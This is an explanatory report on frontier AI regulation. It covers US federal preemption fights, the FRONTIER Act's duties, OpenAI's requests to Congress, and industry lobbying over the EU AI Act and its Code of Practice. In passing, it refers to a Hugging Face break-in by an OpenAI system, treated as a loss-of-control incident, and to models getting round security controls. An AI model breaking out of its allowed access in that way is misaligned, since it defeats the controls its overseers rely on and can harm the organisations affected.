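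Brundage, who now leads an institute that works on verifying AI companies' safety claims, wrote in the Guardian that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. As Lehane describes them, none of the four bills would add the monitoring duty that OpenAI had asked for in August. The Los Angeles Times reported that when California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in that November, he relied on an older state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

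## One national law: the fight over federal rules and state powers

Many AI companies would rather follow one federal law than a patchwork of state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A single federal law would also leave them with fewer bills to fight. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) count cited by Broadband Breakfast. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is therefore what the industry most wants from Congress, although Anthropic opposed the broadest version.

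### What preemption is worth to a company

The value of preemption depends on the federal rule that comes with it. Take a company that already has to report serious incidents to California within 15 days, and suppose California might later shorten that to 24 hours. The federal deadlines in this table are invented.

| Federal law | Company's deadline now | Deadline if California later chooses 24 hours |
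|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Floor of 30 days | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Ceiling of 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Floor of 72 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Ceiling of 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

A lenient federal ceiling immediately reduces the company's duties. A strict ceiling increases them as much as an equally strict floor with the same deadline would, and its only benefit to the company is protection from future California laws. A company that expects little new state regulation would accept almost no extra federal duties in exchange for that protection, while one that fears a revival of SB 1047 might accept quite demanding ones.

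A moratorium is the extreme case, because it cancels California's deadline without replacing it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made this point in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026): "A preemption provision in a bill with no meaningful federal standard is a moratorium". So a company asking for "one national standard" may be asking for more regulation than it has now, or for much less.

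### Attempts without a federal standard

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

The administration then tried to act without Congress. Under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, the "sole responsibility" of a new Justice Department task force is to challenge state AI laws. To succeed, the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a new statute that would override conflicting state laws, in a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast.

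In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

By then Colorado had already replaced its 2024 act with a milder one. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, and the governor signed the replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons to rewrite the act, but the case suggests that a lawsuit can weaken a state law even if no court rules on the suit's legal theory.

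### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment as a discussion draft, not yet introduced as a bill. Unlike the earlier attempts, it combined preemption with substantial federal duties. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also describes provisions on incident reports, whistleblower protection, and independent verification organizations, the licensed private bodies that would check developers' risk management.

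In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

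Trahan defended the exchange by telling Hendrix that one federal standard makes sense for how companies build frontier models, while states should keep full authority over how people use AI in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. The ban would have ended in December 2029 if Congress had passed the bill in 2026. She wanted an end date so that Congress would have to review the law, as it never had to do with Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

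Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Critics of its preemption clause included the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen. They also included 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who warned in a letter that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast reports. For example, a state might require chatbots to refuse to help a teenager plan a suicide. That is a rule about use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. The state could reasonably reply that the draft expressly preserved state laws on the design of AI systems after release, but the company could still argue the point for years.

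Brad Carson, who co-founded the Public First network and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's state. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also opposed federal preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

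### The FRONTIER Act's duties

When the authors split their draft into separate bills, most of the safety provisions went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. It places developers in three tiers, and each tier also bears the duties of those below it:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
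- A "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and regularly report the risks of the models it uses internally.
- A "very large" developer must also hire a licensed verifier to assess it at least every six months.

"Large" has a different meaning here than in California's law and the June draft. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test would cover a heavily funded laboratory that sells very little, which a revenue test alone would miss.

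The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 sets no such minimum. Verifiers would then judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, and a model would pass if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could therefore justify a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

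Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had happened. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. Most violations could be fined up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation, so a month's delay could cost $30 million.

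The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains no such power. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

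Companies would again get something in return, because these orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. After the export restrictions on Anthropic in June, a developer might value a fixed procedure with a hearing and a way to challenge the order in court. But the limit would not apply if the government gave a different reason for acting.

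### What the states would lose

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law Section 9 targets. California might argue that duties already in force aren't "new". The summary is evidence of what the sponsors meant, but it wouldn't bind a judge.

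This clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft did. For example, California's law requiring summaries of training data would probably survive, because those summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk. But the June draft's ban would have lasted three years, while the ban in the bill as introduced would last until Congress changed the law. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own AI bill died after a White House letter, was still attacking a three-year ban on 1 December. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His complaint applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date.

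Timing is another weakness. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so it would override state duties as soon as it became law. Developers would have a year before they needed a federal framework or audit, and probably longer before they needed a verifier. For months, neither state nor federal law might require a framework. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

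The federal and state thresholds also differ. Suppose a developer has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million of AI spending over three years. SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would mostly deregulate this developer. The Act would not require a framework, because the developer has spent too little to count as large, and it would stop California from requiring one.

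The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the federal duties would not apply to it. States couldn't impose their own reporting or audit rules instead, because Section 9 protects AI developers of every size from them.

The July bill also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. As a forum post called *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, any member of the public, including an employee, could report an incident confidentially, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing that employee. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting a violation. California's whistleblower protections might survive,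 since they are not among the three areas. Employees in a state without such a law would have to rely on whatever general protections they already have.

The bill would let states keep their laws on child safety, their rules for their own use of AI, and general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on one of these general laws and could probably have gone ahead under the bill. State attorneys general could also sue to collect the federal penalties. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold, and a lenient federal settlement might end it.

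### What OpenAI asked of Congress

In June, the day before the discussion draft came out, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework based on the state laws, a stronger CAISI and a wider plan for coping with AI's risks to security and public safety. In September it sent Congress a more specific list of requests, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The FRONTIER Act was public by then, so OpenAI's proposals can be compared with it. The first two rows of the table come from the June blueprint and the rest from the September list. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

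| OpenAI's request | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|
| A national framework that builds on state laws | Similar but mostly stricter duties, which displace the state laws |
| CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no stated role for CAISI |
| Common protocols for testing and independent assessment | Licensed verifiers for very large developers, working to federal minimum requirements |
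| Stronger cybersecurity | Frameworks must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights |
| Clear rules on incident reporting | A report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours |
| Compulsory monitoring for misalignment | No separate duty, though verifiers assess how the developer monitors risk |
| Prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls | No duty to tell the organisation affected |
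| Alignment evaluations as a gate before release | A published risk assessment, with no test that a model must pass |

OpenAI asked for more than the sponsors had offered on the last three points. The evaluation gate could matter most because it could stop a release before the danger was imminent, but only if someone other than the developer decided what counts as a pass. The bill moved away from OpenAI's position on CAISI, since the June draft had included a subtitle on the centre, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

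The bill is tougher on enforcement than OpenAI's September post, which named no penalties. It includes daily fines, prison terms and a power to halt training. The Next Web argues that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the list would burden only smaller companies. That is fair for most of the practices, but it overlooks the difference between following them voluntarily and facing a fine for stopping. The bill's tiers would also spare small companies most of the cost.

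### Anthropic and the trade associations

The FRONTIER Act would give the very largest developers outside verifiers similar to the evaluators that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants. These verifiers could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report within seven days if they found that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held. But the bill contains no limit on the pace of research and no antitrust waiver, so it would do little for Amodei's plan to have developers slow down together. An emergency order could stop one company whose model was about to cause a disaster, but it could not set a common pace for the whole industry.

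Amodei opposed the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but it included no federal rule to replace them. We can therefore infer little from his opposition about whether Anthropic would choose a strict federal law that states could not exceed (a ceiling) or one they could add to (a floor).

CCIA makes the most quantitative case for preemption. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion (94%) of this is extra tax revenue that he expects because businesses would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If the extra tax revenue were half as large, the total would be about $320 billion, and if state laws barely slow adoption, little of the total would remain.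 The estimate came out eight months before the FRONTIER Act and covers state AI laws in general. The $600 billion can't be attributed to the bill, because most of the 131 state laws enacted in 2025 have nothing to do with catastrophic risk and would survive it.

Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a more concrete argument at the December debate. Some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that would let them do it, Keith reports. A company can't easily obey both rules. But these are child safety laws, which the FRONTIER Act leaves to the states, so the bill would not fix the conflict in his best example. Schruers also said that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. This is plausible for rules that apply to small businesses, but the frontier laws mostly don't.

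Alan Butler of EPIC answered that Congress could give companies consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Courts could then apply ordinary conflict preemption, under which federal law overrides a state rule if a company can't obey both. This would resolve contradictions between state and federal law, but companies would still have to follow stricter state rules they dislike whenever they could obey both.

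### The November rewrite and the next Congress

On 19 November, 16 days after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

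A federal floor creates its own disputes, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require an incident report within 24 hours, but only when someone is hurt. Its deadline would be stricter than the bill's 72 hours, but its definition of a reportable incident would be narrower. Courts will have to settle such cases if Trahan's text doesn't.

The rewrite would also impose the federal duties on companies without the protection from future state action that made the July bill attractive to them. A company that mainly wanted relief from the states has little reason to support that, but one that wants its competitors held to common rules has more, because the new version would still cover every frontier developer in the country. Companies' responses to the full text should therefore be better evidence of their motives than their support for "national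 standards" has been.

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. This makes a ceiling much less likely, but Democrats still couldn't enact a floor alone. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills need 60 votes to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would need two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

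Some of that help may exist. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. A new House caucus on AI safety includes members of both parties. Not all Republicans want light rules. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes a bill that would require AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The parties may therefore agree on federal duties sooner than on what happens to state law.

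Deadlock would leave AI regulation to the states, where Democrats also gained ground. They took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. If those states pass their own AI laws, a federal law limiting state rules will become more valuable to the industry but harder to pass.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and secondarily to the Science Committee, on the day he introduced it. At the start of December, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and Trahan was still rewriting the bill. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in a Democratic House, and Trahan and Obernolte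 would have to decide whether they still support a joint bill.

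## How the companies shaped the European Union's rules

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a binding law on the most capable models. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. Legislators only outlined the duties for general-purpose models and left the detail to a code of practice and official guidance. Companies could therefore lobby while legislators wrote the Act, while experts drafted the code, and when the EU reopened the Act's deadlines.

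The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each amend the proposal and then negotiate a common text. A company that fails to persuade one institution can try another, or ask its own government to argue for its position in the Council.

### OpenAI's requests in 2022

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, contained nothing on general-purpose AI (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, 2024). It put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the law. Legislators then had to decide who should carry the duties when an employer builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on the company that chose the risky use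 (Perrigo, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). That company knows the use best, but it is often smaller than the model's developer and can't retrain a model it only rents.

OpenAI took the same side. Perrigo obtained the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting at which OpenAI's staff worried that officials would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. He also obtained a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to officials that September, in which it proposed specific wording that readers can compare with the law the EU adopted.

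| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt a general-purpose system from the high-risk duties if its provider forbids high-risk uses, periodically assesses misuse and takes reasonable steps against it | A separate chapter for general-purpose models, which are not high-risk merely because they are general-purpose |
| Drop a clause making a system high-risk if its text could falsely pass for a person's, and rely on labelling rules | No such clause, but labelling rules for chatbots, deepfakes and generated content |
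| Let providers make safety updates without a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules | No general exception for safety updates, only for changes planned in the original assessment |
| Limit the hiring and education categories to uses with a material effect on a person's opportunities | Broad categories, with an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision |

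OpenAI had a good argument for its first request. The draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse the system. A company that looked for misuse could be worse off than one that didn't. OpenAI's wording would have rewarded companies for looking, but it would also have let them largely judge their own safeguards. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI was basically saying "trust us to self-regulate".

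Legislators didn't adopt that wording. In June 2023 the Parliament instead approved a separate category for "foundation models", with duties that included assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI said it had supported the new category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of the deleted clause on human-sounding text that "they got what they asked for". OpenAI did get the deletion it requested, but larger companies were also lobbying for lighter duties, so we can't tell from the outcome how much OpenAI's seven-page document contributed.

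Perrigo contrasted the white paper with Sam Altman's public calls for regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, a threat he later withdrew. The white paper is not strong evidence of hypocrisy, since it was mainly about GPT-3, a much weaker model than those Altman wanted to license. But by threatening to leave Europe, OpenAI was plainly negotiating over the Act's content, whatever it thought of regulation in general.

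### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

The Parliament's text then met opposition in the Council. At a technical meeting on 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy turned against regulating foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Soon afterwards the three governments agreed on a paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

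Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies with much to lose. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, described how much access they had to policymakers. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees, yet its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months later. They also dined with President Macron, as did Stanislas Polu of Dust, another French AI company. Polu later wrote that he had told officials something one week and seen the state announce a decision based on it the next.

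The French transparency authority had barred Cédric O, the former official who lobbied for Mistral, from lobbying his old government colleagues. He still helped start a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Lobby papers obtained by LobbyControl, a German watchdog, show that the company wanted the law to regulate applications of AI but not the models. The German government adopted that position. This is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, because it connects a specific request to a government's policy. But Germany also had its own reasons for wanting a domestic AI industry, and people can reasonably think that the danger of a model depends on how it is used.

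Corporate Europe Observatory also reports a suspicion that Mistral did the "dirty work" of Microsoft and Google, whose own lobbying had declined towards the end. In February 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral, and Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. The timing makes this a fair question, but it doesn't show that the companies planned the investment during the negotiations, and Mistral had enough reasons of its own to oppose the rules.

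The governments got only part of what they wanted. Under the final text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content.

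A provider of a freely available open-source model is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

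These duties are binding, and the Commission can fine companies for breaking them, so the final Act is stricter than the three governments' paper. It is milder than the Parliament's text, which included checks for effects on fundamental rights. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory treats such remarks as signs of capture. They suggest that lobbying worked for the two companies, but a law isn't necessarily bad because companies can comply with it.

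### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how much detail a training summary needs, or which tests count as an adequate risk assessment. It leaves those details to a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which started in September 2024. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts.

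The experts also invited the companies that make the models to separate workshops, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. Some 350 other organisations couldn't attend, and sources told the investigators that these organisations never got the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they wanted answered. Only those given a slot could speak, so participants mostly reacted with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

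Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company may be outnumbered in a large meeting and still have much better access in a small one. The workshops also had a practical reason, since experts who write testing rules need to know how developers test. The Act had not required the Commission to include civil society, and Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, regarded the arrangement as a possible compromise.

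The Commission also hired outside consultants to support the drafting. The lead firm, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft sell its AI assistant to French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. A second firm belonged to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had the largest technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and collected or summarised comments. A biased summary could still have influenced the drafters, but the investigation doesn't identify one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such industry ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

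### Changes between the second and third drafts

The clearest evidence of influence comes from the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had given to member governments, and compared the companies' requests with the third draft, published in March 2025.

| Subject | Before the companies' objections | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers had to assess | An optional risk, assessed only if reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities |
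| Training data bought or taken from others | Due diligence on copyright | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Output that infringes copyright | A prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

Google and Microsoft had asked for the first change in identical words, so they presumably coordinated. The drafters made that change in the third draft, but the text of the Act may also have persuaded them. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", and weak models can discriminate against job applicants just as powerful ones can.

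CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow, because the Act's introductory text mentions harmful bias and privacy among its examples. Members of the European Parliament went further, complaining to the Commission in March 2025 that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported. The Act supports both readings to some extent. Settling its meaning later was risky because a group of appointed experts could adopt a narrower definition after a round of comments, without the majority vote it would have needed in the Parliament.

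Companies resisted the copyright rules most. One participant from a nonprofit said companies had pushed back on outside evaluation too, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". This makes sense commercially, because a developer with a safety team already does much of what a safety chapter requires, while a duty to prove that it obtained its training data lawfully could help authors who want to sue it.

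Companies also had leverage because the Code was voluntary. As a civil society participant pointed out, it would have been nearly useless without the main developers' signatures, so the drafters had a reason to keep it acceptable to those developers. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen then promised that the Code would create no "extra burden". In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage as well.

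The finished Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and a board of member governments approved it in August 2025. According to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), it kept some firm copyright commitments, including one to respect website owners' refusals when collecting web data. The Code's narrower list of mandatory risks doesn't replace the law. When enforcement began in 2026, the Commission still named threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address.

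### Signing the Code, and refusing

Under Article 53, a company that signs the Code may "rely on" it to show that it complies with the Act until the EU has a harmonised standard, an official technical specification for meeting the law. Signing doesn't give the company immunity, and it carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, which would create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that does neither must use "alternative adequate means" to show the Commission that it complies. For example, a signatory can document a model by filling in the Code's standard form, while a company without the Code or a standard has to design its own documentation and persuade the Commission that it is good enough.

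Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a July 2025 post on X, it said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions overreach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation.

Meta, which signed no part of the Code, had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper, and the later concessions evidently didn't satisfy it. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His second objection is hard to apply to the final text as a whole, since critics thought parts of it fell short of the Act, but he and the critics could be objecting to different provisions. Promises about risk management may also burden Meta more than its rivals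 because it publishes open models.

Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by the Act, and xAI still has to comply with copyright law and the transparency rules. A signature is therefore modest evidence that a company supports regulation. It shows that the company found the Code a cheaper or safer way to prove compliance than designing its own. OpenAI had another possible use for the Code, because that August it asked California to accept signing the Code as a substitute for state requirements. If California had agreed, a concession won in the EU could also have weakened the state's rules.

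### The Omnibus and its delays

According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, the Commission refused requests from technology businesses and their customers in mid-2025 to delay enforcement of the Act. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in an open letter that July. On 19 November the Commission changed course and proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties they postponed would have begun.

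| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

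The Omnibus also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to take measures that support this understanding, but it gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it is therefore misleading to say only that the EU delayed the AI Act.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the official reasons. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national oversight bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission first wanted to link the new start dates to the readiness of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This was sensible because further delays to the standards could otherwise have delayed the law too.

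The European bodies writing those standards are private organisations, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that they were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Companies that gain from a delay were thus well represented among the people whose late work justified it. The findings were published ten months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and they don't show that anyone worked slowly on purpose. Standards for discrimination or fairness are also harder to write than standards for machine parts. A stronger objection to the delay is that companies don't legally need a standard to comply, only a way to show that they meet the requirements. But a small company could find it expensive to work out its own way of doing that.

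The frontier developers got little direct relief. The postponed duties fall mainly on companies that build or use AI for sensitive purposes, though the delay may make it easier for developers to sell to them. Enforcement started on time for general-purpose models, where the Code partly filled the gap left by missing standards. Mistral and the other companies behind the letter had wanted the pause to cover these models too.

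### Pressure from Washington

American companies also had their government's help, under President Biden as well as President Trump. In October 2022 the Biden administration argued in an unofficial paper to the EU that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, because a provider may not know how customers use its system. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reproduces the passage. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were making much the same case at the time. The adopted Act doesn't put the high-risk duties on every general-purpose model, which is the result both the companies and the administration wanted. The unofficial paper doesn't show whether either of them persuaded the other, or the EU.

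The Trump administration also made threats. In February 2025 it ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies, and Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" the technology. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and urging it to pause the Act. Campaigners think the largest companies were using the government to put pressure on the EU. However, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the final Code a few months later, so the letter did not reliably indicate what each company would accept.

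A government can help companies by threatening tariffs, a form of pressure that companies can't easily buy. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* calculates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. But a tariff could cost European exporters billions of euros, and those exporters could complain to their own governments. Commission officials might then hesitate to impose a fine even if no AI company had lobbied them against it.

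This pressure has had mixed results so far. The Commission didn't pause the duties for general-purpose models. It did postpone those for high-risk systems, but European companies had asked for that too. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law on digital markets. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The case shows that the Commission will sometimes fine an American company despite the threats. But it had not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's general-purpose rules, so it had not faced the same choice over a frontier model.

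## How long rules take, and why

The European Commission could not have fined a frontier developer under the AI Act before August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. California went from a first text to enforceable duties in one year. The table gives the main dates for five measures, with the months since the previous stage in brackets. The AI Act dates for duties and sanctions are those for general-purpose models. The months are rounded, so a row may not add up exactly.

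| Measure | First text | Became law | Duties begin | Sanctions available | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 (39) | August 2025 (12) | August 2026 (12) | 63 |
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | September 2025 (9) | January 2026 (3) | January 2026 (0) | 12 |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | December 2025 (9) | January 2027 (12) | January 2027 (0) | 22 |
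| SB 315, Illinois | By May 2026 | 2026 | 2028 for audits | 2028 for audits | – |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | June 2026 | Not passed | A year after passage for frameworks and audits | Not before the duties begin | – |

The totals depend on which text the count starts from. California looks quick partly because Scott Wiener had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. The state's total is 23 months if the count starts with that bill's introduction in February 2024. The EU's total falls to about 51 months if the count starts in May 2022, when France proposed to cover general-purpose models.

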